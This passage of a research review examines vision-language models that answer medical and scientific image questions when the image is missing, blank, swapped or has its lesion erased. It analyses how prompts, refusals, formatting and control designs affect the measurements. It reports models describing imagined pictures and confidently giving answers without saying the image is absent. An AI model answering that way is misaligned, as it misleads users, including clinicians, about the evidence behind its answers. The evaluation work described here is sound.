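The measurement is looser than the definition, because it counts a one-word "Yes" as a mirage for expressing no doubt, even though the answer describes nothing. Instructions that ask for short answers could therefore raise the rate by leaving no room for a caveat. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave blank or mismatched pictures to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small Alibaba model. Instructing it to answer directly doubled its mirage rate from 45% to 90%.

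The same researchers checked the Stanford judging method against human labels for 420 responses. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the method overcounted mirages when the model had received the wrong picture. For blank pictures, its labels agreed well with the human labels, with a kappa of at least 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A blank picture isn't quite the same as a missing one, but the close agreement makes it unlikely that judging errors explain most of the Phantom-0 result.

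### How much accuracy remains without the images

Phantom-0 has no answer key, so it can't show how often a mirage is correct. For that, Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six existing benchmarks, kept the prompts unchanged and calculated a mirage-score:

mirage-score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

Three of the benchmarks are medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions). The others are MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, and two sets of video questions. The four models were GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

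Guessing alone can produce a fairly high mirage-score. The VQA-RAD questions in this test have yes-or-no answers, so a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage-score of 50/80, or 63%. A high score also doesn't show that a model ignores images when it has them, since it may reach the same answer one way with the image and another way without it.

For three of the models, the paper also gives counts of correct answers without images, as part of a method for removing questions that don't need an image. The mirage-scores below are calculated from those counts.

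| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
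| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |

These nine scores average 63%, which is lower than the headline figure, but the two needn't match because the headline figure also covers a fourth model and three more benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues also state that, in every combination they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. By these counts, that isn't true of Gemini-3-Pro on either medical benchmark. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a separate run.

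Correcting for guessing lowers the figures further. If every MedXpertQA-MM question has five options, random guessing scores 20%, which puts GPT-5.1 23.9 points above chance without images and 45.5 points above with them. Without images, it therefore kept about 52% of its above-chance accuracy, which is still a lot for a test of medical image reading.

The benchmark prompts also named the dataset. When the researchers tested this separately on Gemini-3-Pro, its accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM was higher if the prompt named the dataset. They believe the model had picked up patterns, and perhaps some of the test questions, from these public datasets during training, and that the name helped it use them.

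A threshold shift like the one in the MRI study is an unlikely explanation. In these benchmarks the correct option changes from question to question, so favouring one option wouldn't help much. The name must have led the model either to choose correctly more often or to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

### GPT-5.1 with a guess prompt

Asadi and colleagues compared leaving the image implied with admitting it was missing, using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. In one condition, they sent the usual prompt without the image. In the other, they also told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess based on its knowledge and write down its reason.

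GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions correctly on MicroVQA, 877 of 2,000 on MedXpertQA-MM and 829 of 1,730 on MMMU-Pro when the image was implied. It scored lower on all three with the guess prompt. The researchers show the guess-prompt scores in a chart and call the decline significant, but they don't give its size in the text.

With the image implied, GPT-5.1 did better in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. If the prompts were equivalent and the subjects independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries. The direction of the effect on MMMU-Pro is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the split doesn't show how large the effect is.

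Benchmark designers use guess prompts to find questions that a model can answer without the image, and MicroVQA was filtered this way to remove them. If a model does worse with a guess prompt, whatever the cause, some of those questions will stay in the benchmark undetected.

### The argument for two modes of answering

Asadi and colleagues draw a further conclusion about how the model works. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

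1. GPT-5.1 received the same questions with both prompts, and no image with either.
2. It answered fewer of them correctly with the guess prompt.
3. If it were simply choosing the most probable answer from the text, it should have done equally well with both.
4. In the published examples, its explanations with the guess prompt rely on clues that a reader can also find in the question. With the image implied, it describes a picture that would support its answer.

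They infer that the model has two modes. When the prompt asks for a guess, the model cautiously relies on the obvious clues. When the prompt implies an image, it behaves as if the image exists, which somehow lets it use less obvious patterns in the benchmark. They describe this explanation as an inference that needs testing.

The same researchers trained a small text-only model that beat image-reading models on a chest X-ray benchmark, which is good evidence that such patterns exist. But this doesn't show that GPT-5.1 uses them only when a prompt implies an image.

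The weakest step is assuming that a model working from text alone would do equally well with both prompts. The prompt is part of the text, and the MRI study showed that a change of wording can alter a model's answers even when neither version comes with an image. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't require a separate mode.

Besides stating that the image was missing, the added passage asked the model to guess, use its own knowledge and give a written reason. It followed a prompt that still told the model to answer from the provided image, so the full instructions were contradictory. Any of these features might have lowered the score.

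Being told to guess could, for instance, lead a model to reason less. The researchers ran their benchmark tests with extended reasoning because it gave higher accuracy, so reasoning less could plausibly lower the model's score. Comparing the length of the reasoning under each prompt would test this. A model might also become more cautious and choose vaguer or safer options. That would fit the "conservative" half of the two-mode account, but it wouldn't require the model to have special access to hidden patterns in the other mode.

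The explanations in the examples are weak evidence about the mechanism. Asadi and colleagues argue that a fluent explanation can't show whether a model used visual evidence. For the same reason, a description of an imaginary picture doesn't show that imagining it helped the model find the answer.

The comparison also has no neutral prompt, so we can't tell whether implying an image raised the score or admitting its absence lowered it. Some benchmark questions describe the case in enough detail that a researcher could delete every reference to the image and still have a sensible question. If GPT-5.1 scored about the same on these edited questions as it did on the originals with the image implied, that would suggest the guess prompt lowered the score.

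This result comes from one model and one wording of each prompt. Testing several paraphrases on several models would be a fairly easy way to find out whether the effect is general.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

The simplest rival explanation is that GPT-5.1 declined more questions when the prompt admitted that the image was missing. Suppose a model has an accuracy of a on the questions it answers and declines a fraction r of all questions. If declining counts as a wrong answer, its overall accuracy is

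accuracy = (1 − r) × a

With the image implied, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. If a guess prompt led it to decline one question in ten, and its accuracy on the rest stayed the same, its score would fall to 39.5%. This is again a threshold effect, here in whether the model answers at all. The benchmark prompt required the model to choose an option, which probably reduced refusals.

A test using multi-view images shows how far refusals can distort a score. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) asked models about two photographs of the same scene, then removed the photographs and repeated the questions. Without the photographs, Google's Gemma-4-31B declined all 300 questions about whether the two views were consistent and scored 0%. It also declined 293 of 300 questions about which of two objects was closer to a third and scored 1.7%, compared with 86.3% with the photographs.

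Gemma was the only one of the four models in this test that ever declined to answer, though the scores alone could make it look unusually bad at guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B answered "yes" to every consistency question, with or without the photographs, and scored 50% both times because half the correct answers were "yes". Its mirage-score on this task is 100% and Gemma's is 0%, although both models scored about 50% with the photographs, no better than chance.

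Gemma's refusals also depended on the task. It declined only 21 of 700 questions that required counting objects across the two photographs, although those photographs were also missing.

Badly formatted answers can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether claims about the positions of objects in a picture were true, and counted any answer in an invalid format as wrong. An NVIDIA Llama model scored 24.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A hint that restated where the claim placed each object raised its accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, but a hint that swapped the two objects still raised it by 16.5 points. Misleading information is unlikely to have improved the model's understanding of the picture that much. Ma and colleagues attribute part of the gains to fewer invalidly formatted answers.

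The five-model test by Ahmed and colleagues had a related problem. They sent each model 4,751 questions with and without the image, and limited most responses to 128 tokens. That limit probably cut off many answers before the model had named an option. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of the questions without images and 38.4% of those with them. The researchers rightly don't count an empty response as a refusal. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions had four options, the five models averaged only 10% even with images. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on the same benchmark in the Stanford study.

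Unfinished answers were also a known risk in the Stanford study, which lowered the reasoning setting of OpenAI's model from high to medium when it removed the images, because the high setting sometimes led to endless loops that ran into the token limit. Checks on some of the datasets found that this change made no significant difference to accuracy. For the guess-prompt comparison, it would help to know how many answers were wrong, declined or unreadable with each prompt. If the gap remained among questions that the model answered properly with both prompts, neither refusals nor formatting could explain it.

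### How often newer models mention the missing image

The test by Ahmed and colleagues included five medical benchmarks. The table gives averages for two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-4-Scout, and three commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The first three columns of figures are for responses without images. The accuracy figures exclude empty responses, nearly all of which came from GPT-5.5.

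| Benchmark | Answered | Declined | Empty | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | 48% | 36% | 16% | 31% | 67% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 49% | 37% | 14% | 28% | 46% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 75% | 13% | 12% | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 86% | 0% | 14% | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions) | 80% | 3% | 17% | 41% | 43% |

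The models declined most often on the two benchmarks with many short, open questions, where the image also made a large difference. They almost never declined on MicroVQA or MedXpertQA-MM, where it added only about three points and one point respectively (the accuracies in the table are rounded). But Ahmed and colleagues found that the link between how often models declined and how much the image helped nearly disappears within multiple-choice questions and within open-ended ones. The models may mostly be reacting to whether the prompt offers a list of options, rather than to whether they need the image.

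Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report figures for models from late 2026, though from outside medicine. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, they tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory images and data in chemistry, biology and materials science. They removed the images but kept the rest of the prompt, which told the model to read the question and images carefully and to give a final answer. A response counted as acknowledging the problem only if it pointed out that the image was missing and gave no concrete answer. Across all models, 9.2% of responses met this standard.

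The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows the model's accuracy on questions where it did not withhold its answer for this reason.

| Model | Acknowledged missing image | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Accuracy without images, excluding acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% | 37.0% | 12.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 37.3% |
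| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 44.2% | 24.5% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% | 30.6% | 20.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% | 54.9% | 31.4% | 31.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra do almost equally well with images. Without them, Gemini scores 31.4% and Astra 19.9%, but this gap could come entirely from how often each model answered. Astra declined nearly half the questions because the image was missing. On the questions it answered, it was right 38.3% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Gemini. Astra may have declined the harder questions, so these figures don't prove that it is better at guessing from the text.

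Newer models aren't consistently better at acknowledging a missing image. OpenAI's rate rose from 13.1% for GPT-5.5 to 48.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's went from 1.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never acknowledged a missing image in 1,116 attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 33 times. (Claude Opus 5.5 also refused 500 of the questions with images, which explains much of its low score in that condition.)

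A low rate here isn't the same as a high mirage rate, because Han and colleagues count a guess that comes with a warning about the missing image as an ordinary answer. In Phantom-0, a response that expresses any doubt doesn't count as a mirage. Han and colleagues also point out that a model may have made a reasonable guess from the text, since the prompt asked for an answer.

### Two kinds of mirage

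Scores alone don't show whether a model that answers without an image is relying on the text or on something more like an imagined picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They propose two kinds of mirage. In a textual-bias mirage, the model answers from the question's wording and ignores visual information. In a spurious-image mirage, it builds an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. If they are right, removing verbal clues from benchmark questions would prevent only textual-bias mirages.

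This division resembles the two modes proposed for GPT-5.1, but it is between questions rather than prompts. Ben-Levi and colleagues didn't use a guess prompt.

They took questions from several benchmarks and had GPT-4o-mini reword each one in four ways without changing its meaning. They then ran every version with and without the image. If a model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled its response to the real image mirage-like. If it responded that it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled its response to the real image non-mirage. Some questions received both labels across their different wordings, so rewording alone was enough to change whether a model answered as if the missing image were there.

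These questions provided matched pairs for training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the model's internal activations. Chance accuracy is 50%. For comparison, the researchers trained another classifier on only the words of the responses.

| Model | Benchmark | Probe on activations | Classifier on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
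| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The activations contain some information about the label that the words don't, most clearly on VQA-RAD. Another probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached up to 97%. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the labels depend on how similar the two responses are, and the probe used activations averaged over those responses.

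Ben-Levi and colleagues think VQA-RAD gives the clearest signal because nearly all its mirages are the spurious-image kind, while the other benchmarks mix the two kinds. They asked GPT-5-mini which questions a person would need the image to answer. Among questions with mirage-like responses, it judged that 98% needed the image on VQA-RAD, 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. But it judged the same of 99% of the VQA-RAD questions with non-mirage responses, so nearly all VQA-RAD questions seem to need the image, whether or not they produce mirages.

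Better evidence is how much the question's text helps the model. The researchers measured Ovis2.5-2B's log probability of the correct answer when the prompt included the question and when it only asked "What is the answer?" Including the question raised the log probability by an average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but lowered it by 0.41 on VQA-RAD. The text of a VQA-RAD question therefore gives this model little help, so textual clues are less likely to explain its mirages there.

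A more direct test didn't support the theory. If the two kinds of mirage were interfering with each other in the mixed benchmarks, training separate probes on questions that need the image and questions that don't should have improved accuracy, but it stayed at 58% to 61%. The researchers suggest that models may need images for different things than people do. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis, and say that confirming it would require changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes too.

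## How to test whether a model used the image

Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of image use inside a model. Most researchers instead test for it by changing the image, keeping the text the same and comparing the answers. The result depends heavily on how they change the image, because a model can react to a missing or odd-looking picture as well as to the loss of medical evidence.

### What visual grounding means

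An answer is visually grounded if it depends on the relevant content of the supplied image. If the question is whether a lung has collapsed, the relevant content is whatever in the X-ray shows the state of the lung, not the brightness of the film or the lettering in the corner. A grounded answer changes when the relevant content changes enough to alter the correct answer, and stays the same when only irrelevant content changes.

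Grounding is different from accuracy. A model that calls every collapsed lung healthy and every healthy lung collapsed is perfectly grounded, because its answers depend entirely on the image, but it is always wrong. A model that always answers "no" when asked whether a lung is collapsed isn't grounded at all, but it will usually be right if most of the lungs are healthy.

When a score rises after someone adds a scan, the model may have responded to any of these:

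- the claim in the prompt that an image exists
- the presence of an image, whatever it shows
- the relevant content of this patient's image

Only a response to the relevant content is visual grounding.

### Crossing the preamble with the image

A crossed design tests every combination of two factors, here the availability preamble (absent or present) and the image (none, an irrelevant one or the patient's own scan). The rest of the text stays the same. The table gives invented accuracies for the same 1,000 people in all six conditions.

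| | No image | Irrelevant image | Real scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preamble | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Preamble | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Let S(p, i) be the score with image i, where p is 1 if the prompt contains the preamble and 0 if it doesn't. Then

framing effect = S(1, none) − S(0, none) = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10

presence effect = S(1, irrelevant) − S(1, none) = 0.71 − 0.70 = 0.01

content effect = S(1, real) − S(1, irrelevant) = 0.75 − 0.71 = 0.04

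The three add up to 0.15, the multimodal gain from the plain record to the announced scan. Someone who ran only those two conditions might attribute the whole gain to the scan, although its content contributed 0.04.

Without the preamble, the content effect is 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08. The interaction is the difference that the preamble makes to the content effect:

interaction = [S(1, real) − S(1, irrelevant)] − [S(0, real) − S(0, irrelevant)] = 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04

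A negative interaction means the scan's content adds less when the prompt includes a statement that a scan is present. A positive interaction would mean the statement helps the model use the scan, which would be a good reason to keep the statement in the prompt.

If there is an interaction, the preamble's share of the gain depends on the order in which the researcher adds the preamble and the scan. If the preamble is added first, it contributes 0.10 of the 0.15. If the scan is added first, its presence contributes 0.02 and its content 0.08, so the preamble contributes only 0.05.

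Accuracy can also change because the decision threshold moves, so the calculation is worth repeating with AUC. If the irrelevant image is a photograph of a dog, it contradicts the brain scans described in the preamble, and the contradiction may affect the answer. Using another patient's brain scan avoids this problem.

### The missing conditions in the MRI study

Vu and Balloccu tested five conditions, which cover only part of this grid. Two of them also include the patient's brain volumes as text, so the grid needs an extra row.

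| | No image | Irrelevant image | Real scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preamble | text-only | missing | missing |
| Preamble | preamble-only | missing | preamble plus image |
| Preamble and written brain volumes | missing | swapped image | full input |

Comparing the text-only and preamble-only conditions isolates the framing effect, because they differ only in the preamble. But no condition supplied an image without the preamble, so it is unknown whether announcing the scan changed how much it helped.

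The effect of including any picture is also hard to separate from the effect of what the picture shows. Adding the brain picture to the preamble did not raise Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 on the depression data. The picture's content may not have helped, or it may have helped while the presence of a picture hurt at least as much. Testing an irrelevant picture with the same text would distinguish these possibilities.

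Vu and Balloccu tested irrelevant pictures only alongside the patient's written brain volumes, which came from the same MRI scan as the original picture. After the swap, a model could therefore still use some of the scan's information. An unchanged score shows at most that the original picture added little to the written measurements, not that the model ignores MRI evidence. The results for the dog photograph and the stylised brain were also not reported separately, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

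Three more conditions are needed to fill the most important gaps: the real picture without the preamble, an unrelated picture without the preamble, and an unrelated picture with the preamble but without the written volumes. Swapping the written volumes between patients would test the volumes separately.

### Removing the image

Deleting the image is the simplest control. It shows how many questions a model can answer from the text alone, but not whether the answers it loses depended on relevant visual content. Vision-language models learn to answer questions about pictures mainly from examples that include a picture, so a visual question without one is unfamiliar input. The model may decline to answer, ask for the image or fall back on an answer it gives often.

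Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, measured accuracy on 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks under four conditions: the real image, no image, a uniform grey rectangle, and a shuffled image. They made the shuffled image by cutting the real one into small squares and rearranging them at random, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the colours and textures.

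The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three further-trained versions of it. One was trained on text-only questions and another on questions with images, both using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The third was the researchers' own model, CORAL, which earned an extra reward during training if its answer changed when they replaced the image with a similar-looking one that had a different correct answer.

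| Accuracy | Real image | Grey image | Shuffled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Trained on text-only questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Trained on questions with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The original model's score falls 22 points when the image is removed but only 13 when a grey rectangle replaces it. The rectangle contains no medical evidence either, so the loss of that evidence can't explain the other 9 points.

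The choice of control can change the conclusion. Before the model was trained on questions with images, removing the image lowered its score by 22 points. After training, removal lowered it by only 4, which suggests that the model had become far less dependent on images. But replacing the image with a grey one lowered the score by 13.0 points before training and 12.5 after, which suggests that its dependence hardly changed. Zafar and colleagues interpret the small removal loss as a sign that the trained model relies little on images, but it may also have learned to give a proper answer whatever the input.

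A sensible precaution is to test the model under several conditions that give it no useful image information and use the highest score as the baseline, since, allowing for chance, the model can score at least that well from the text alone. Against this baseline, the real image adds about 13 points for the original model, 4 for the version trained with images and 12 for CORAL. CORAL is 6.7 points more accurate than the original (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5), but its score with a grey image rose by a similar amount. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of better image use, especially as CORAL's training also drew on three of the four benchmarks.

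### Replacing it with a blank

A blank image keeps the image tokens in the input, which removes one source of disturbance, but a grey rectangle is obviously not a scan. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) showed nine commercial models grey rectangles in place of 183 images with lesions. None of the models reported a lesion, and each responded with a request for a better image. That response is appropriate, but it doesn't show how the same models respond to a plausible image.

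A model's default answers can also distort the results. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that normally respond to the X-ray either answered "no" or gave no answer to every question about a finding. Their accuracy would have fallen to zero on a test where every patient had the finding, which would look like complete dependence on the image, but they would have scored 100% if no patient had it.

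The largest blank-image test in this report comes from *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used software to turn private radiology reports into 33,870 multiple-choice questions about the scans of 2,509 cancer patients. Because the reports were private, the questions could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers then compared three models' accuracy with the scan and with a blank image, having decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 as negligible.

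With another set of brain scans, this gave 30 comparisons, four of which are in the table. "Checklist" questions come from standard reporting forms, and "report" questions come from the radiologist's free text.

| Scans and questions | Model | Scan | Blank | Difference | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT, report | MedGemma 1.0 27B | 0.646 | 0.355 | +0.291 | 0.316 |
| Liver MRI, checklist | GPT-5.2 | 0.398 | 0.241 | +0.157 | 0.291 |
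| Brain MRI (public), report | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.805 | 0.811 | −0.007 | 0.297 |
| Lung CT, checklist | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.563 | 0.726 | −0.163 | 0.460 |

Seventeen of the 30 differences in accuracy between the scan and the blank were reliably different from zero, and in seven of those, accuracy was higher with the blank. Sixteen differences were reliably within the margin, including three that were also reliably different from zero, meaning that the effect was real but negligible. Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate with the scan in three checklist comparisons, by 0.065, 0.133 and 0.163, although the paper's text places all of the model's differences within the margin.

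Testing a model with a blank image can exaggerate the value of a scan. On liver MRI, GPT-5.2's accuracy with the blank is below chance, so about 0.05 of the 0.157 difference comes from the blank itself lowering accuracy rather than from the loss of the scan.

An unchanged score can also mean that the picture was unreadable. Liu and colleagues had to fit 144 slices of each scan into one picture, with at most about 128 by 128 pixels per slice. But the liver CT pictures did contain usable information, because MedGemma gained 0.291 from them. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 0.007 on the same type of question, but it scored 0.609 with the blank image, so it may have got from the text much of what MedGemma got from the pictures.

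### Another patient's scan, with the same or the opposite diagnosis

An evaluator can replace the image with another patient's scan, which is less likely to cause refusals because it looks like a normal input. An answer based on the image should stay the same if that patient has the same diagnosis and change if the diagnosis is the opposite. The evaluator needs both swaps because a model that always answers "yes" passes every same-diagnosis swap, and a model whose answers vary at random passes many opposite-diagnosis swaps.

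For 1,852 yes-or-no questions about findings in chest X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the original X-ray with one that had the same diagnosis, and separately with one that had the opposite diagnosis. Among the questions each system had answered correctly with the original, they counted how many answers changed after each swap. The opposite-diagnosis count minus the same-diagnosis count is zero for any system that ignores the image.

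| System | Changed, same diagnosis | Changed, opposite diagnosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

(Gemma's difference covers slightly fewer questions than its two percentages.)

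LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers did change with the image, but about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it differed, so the changes had little to do with the finding.

The other three models kept about half their correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one showing the opposite. A model can keep its answer in this test either by relying on the text or by misreading the new X-ray. The image-only classifier, a simple statistical model that receives no text, still kept 40% of its correct answers, so it must have misread many of the replacement X-rays.

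Swapping in another patient's image also changes the age, build and medical devices shown, all at once. When Lotfinia and colleagues looked only at replacements taken from the same angle as the original, the differences for the four image-using systems shrank from 23–42 points to 16–34 points. Some of the systems' response may therefore have been to the change in angle.

A swap test also needs a reliable label for how the new image answers the question being asked. Zafar and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one that had a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. But each replacement image was labelled with the answer to the question it originally came with. An X-ray labelled "no" for a fracture may still show the fluid that the model is being asked about. The old answer would then still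 be correct, and accuracy shouldn't fall.

### Erasing the lesion

A more precise test removes only the finding. Gurram and colleagues used inpainting, which fills a marked region with plausible tissue, to erase lesions from 219 images, including colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT. Inpainting can leave traces, so a model might answer "absent" because it detects the editing rather than because the lesion is gone. The researchers therefore made a control copy of each image, leaving the lesion intact and inpainting a region of the same shape elsewhere.

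Their measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

ESG = share of erased images answered "absent" − share of control images answered "absent"

Replies that refer the case to a doctor count as "absent". A model that always gives the same answer has an ESG of zero, as does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit. A perfect model scores 1.

| Model | Lesion images correct | Erased lesions still reported | ESG |
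|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 0.269 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 0.758 |

The nine commercial models were almost equally accurate on images with lesions, at 83% to 89%, but they differed by up to 20 points in how often they reported a lesion that the researchers had erased. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the nine, answered "absent" on 59% of erased images and 12% of control images, so its answers depended on the lesion, though far less than they should have.

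In an interim round of checks, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erasures and accepted only 20 as free of the finding. The commercial models still reported the finding 43% of the time on those 20 (95% interval 32% to 56%), compared with 65% on the other 16. Leftover traces of the lesion probably explain part of why the models kept reporting the finding, but not all of it. The models may also be using the surroundings, such as an instrument next to where a polyp used to be, in which case they would be using the image but not its relevant content.

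The researchers' own model, MedScope-4B, was trained on edited images and did much better on this test. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each pair with one frame that showed a polyp and one that didn't. Its equivalent score fell to 0.243, the same as that of the model it was built from. The control edit rules out a model that treats all edits alike, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that success on edited images carries over to unedited ones.

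Blacking out the lesion is a cruder alternative that leaves an obvious patch. When Lotfinia and colleagues did this, MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5% of its correct answers and the image-only classifier changed 6.3%. The classifier's only input was the image, so changing few answers when a region is covered doesn't prove that a system ignores the image. It may rely on signs elsewhere in the picture.

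### Paired questions with opposite answers

One test is to keep the image the same and change the question. Gurram and colleagues describe ProbMed, a benchmark that pairs a question about a real finding in a medical image with one about an invented finding, and gives credit only if the model answers both correctly. A model that always answers "yes" gets no credit, and one that guesses at random gets credit for a quarter of the pairs on average.

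This is a good check for a bias toward "yes", but it is weak evidence that the model used the image, because a model might reject the invented finding just for sounding unlikely. A stronger test is to ask the same question about two images with opposite correct answers. If random sampling is off, a model that uses only the text must give the same answer both times, so it can never get both right. The unedited polyp frames form such pairs.

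### Tests in which images clearly helped

Images make a large difference on some benchmarks. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 2,000 four-option questions from PMC-VQA, a benchmark built from figures in medical papers. Each model's answer was whichever letter from A to D it gave the highest probability. No model could decline to answer, so refusals can't explain the results.

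| Model | With images | Without images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48.7% | 32.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.9% | 36.5% | 17.4 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 41.5% | 21.9% | 19.6 |
| InternVL2-2B | 31.7% | 21.9% | 9.8 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.9 |

Chance is 25%, but a model that always chose B would score 31.9%. Without images, Qwen3-VL-2B does barely better than that, so almost all its skill on this test seems to depend on the images.

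The largest drop is less convincing evidence that a model used the image. SmolVLM2 and InternVL2 both score 21.9% without images, which is exactly the share of questions whose answer is A, so they probably chose A every time. Ma, Jia and colleagues suggest that these models default to the most frequent answer position, but that position is B. Part of the drop therefore comes from the change of input rather than the loss of evidence.

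A model can show a large framing effect on one task and still use images on another. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's depression diagnoses changed greatly when a prompt merely mentioned MRI, but the model does benefit from images on PMC-VQA. In *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, Wang (2026) measured its accuracy on 2,000 questions as 51.7% with the correct image, 36.5% without an image and 31.3% with an image from elsewhere in the dataset. In the crossed design's terms, the presence of an image lowers accuracy by about 5 points, and the content of the correct image raises it by about 20.

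The chest X-ray audit supports the same conclusion. On questions that required the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B beat a medical language model that received only the text by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on patients with the finding and on patients without it. Qwen3-VL-32B beat the text-only model by 7.7 points and MedGemma-1.5-4B beat it by 4.6. But on a subset where every finding was present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, 4.5 points above Gemma. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on that subset, so a benchmark with such lopsided answers can hide a real ability to read images.

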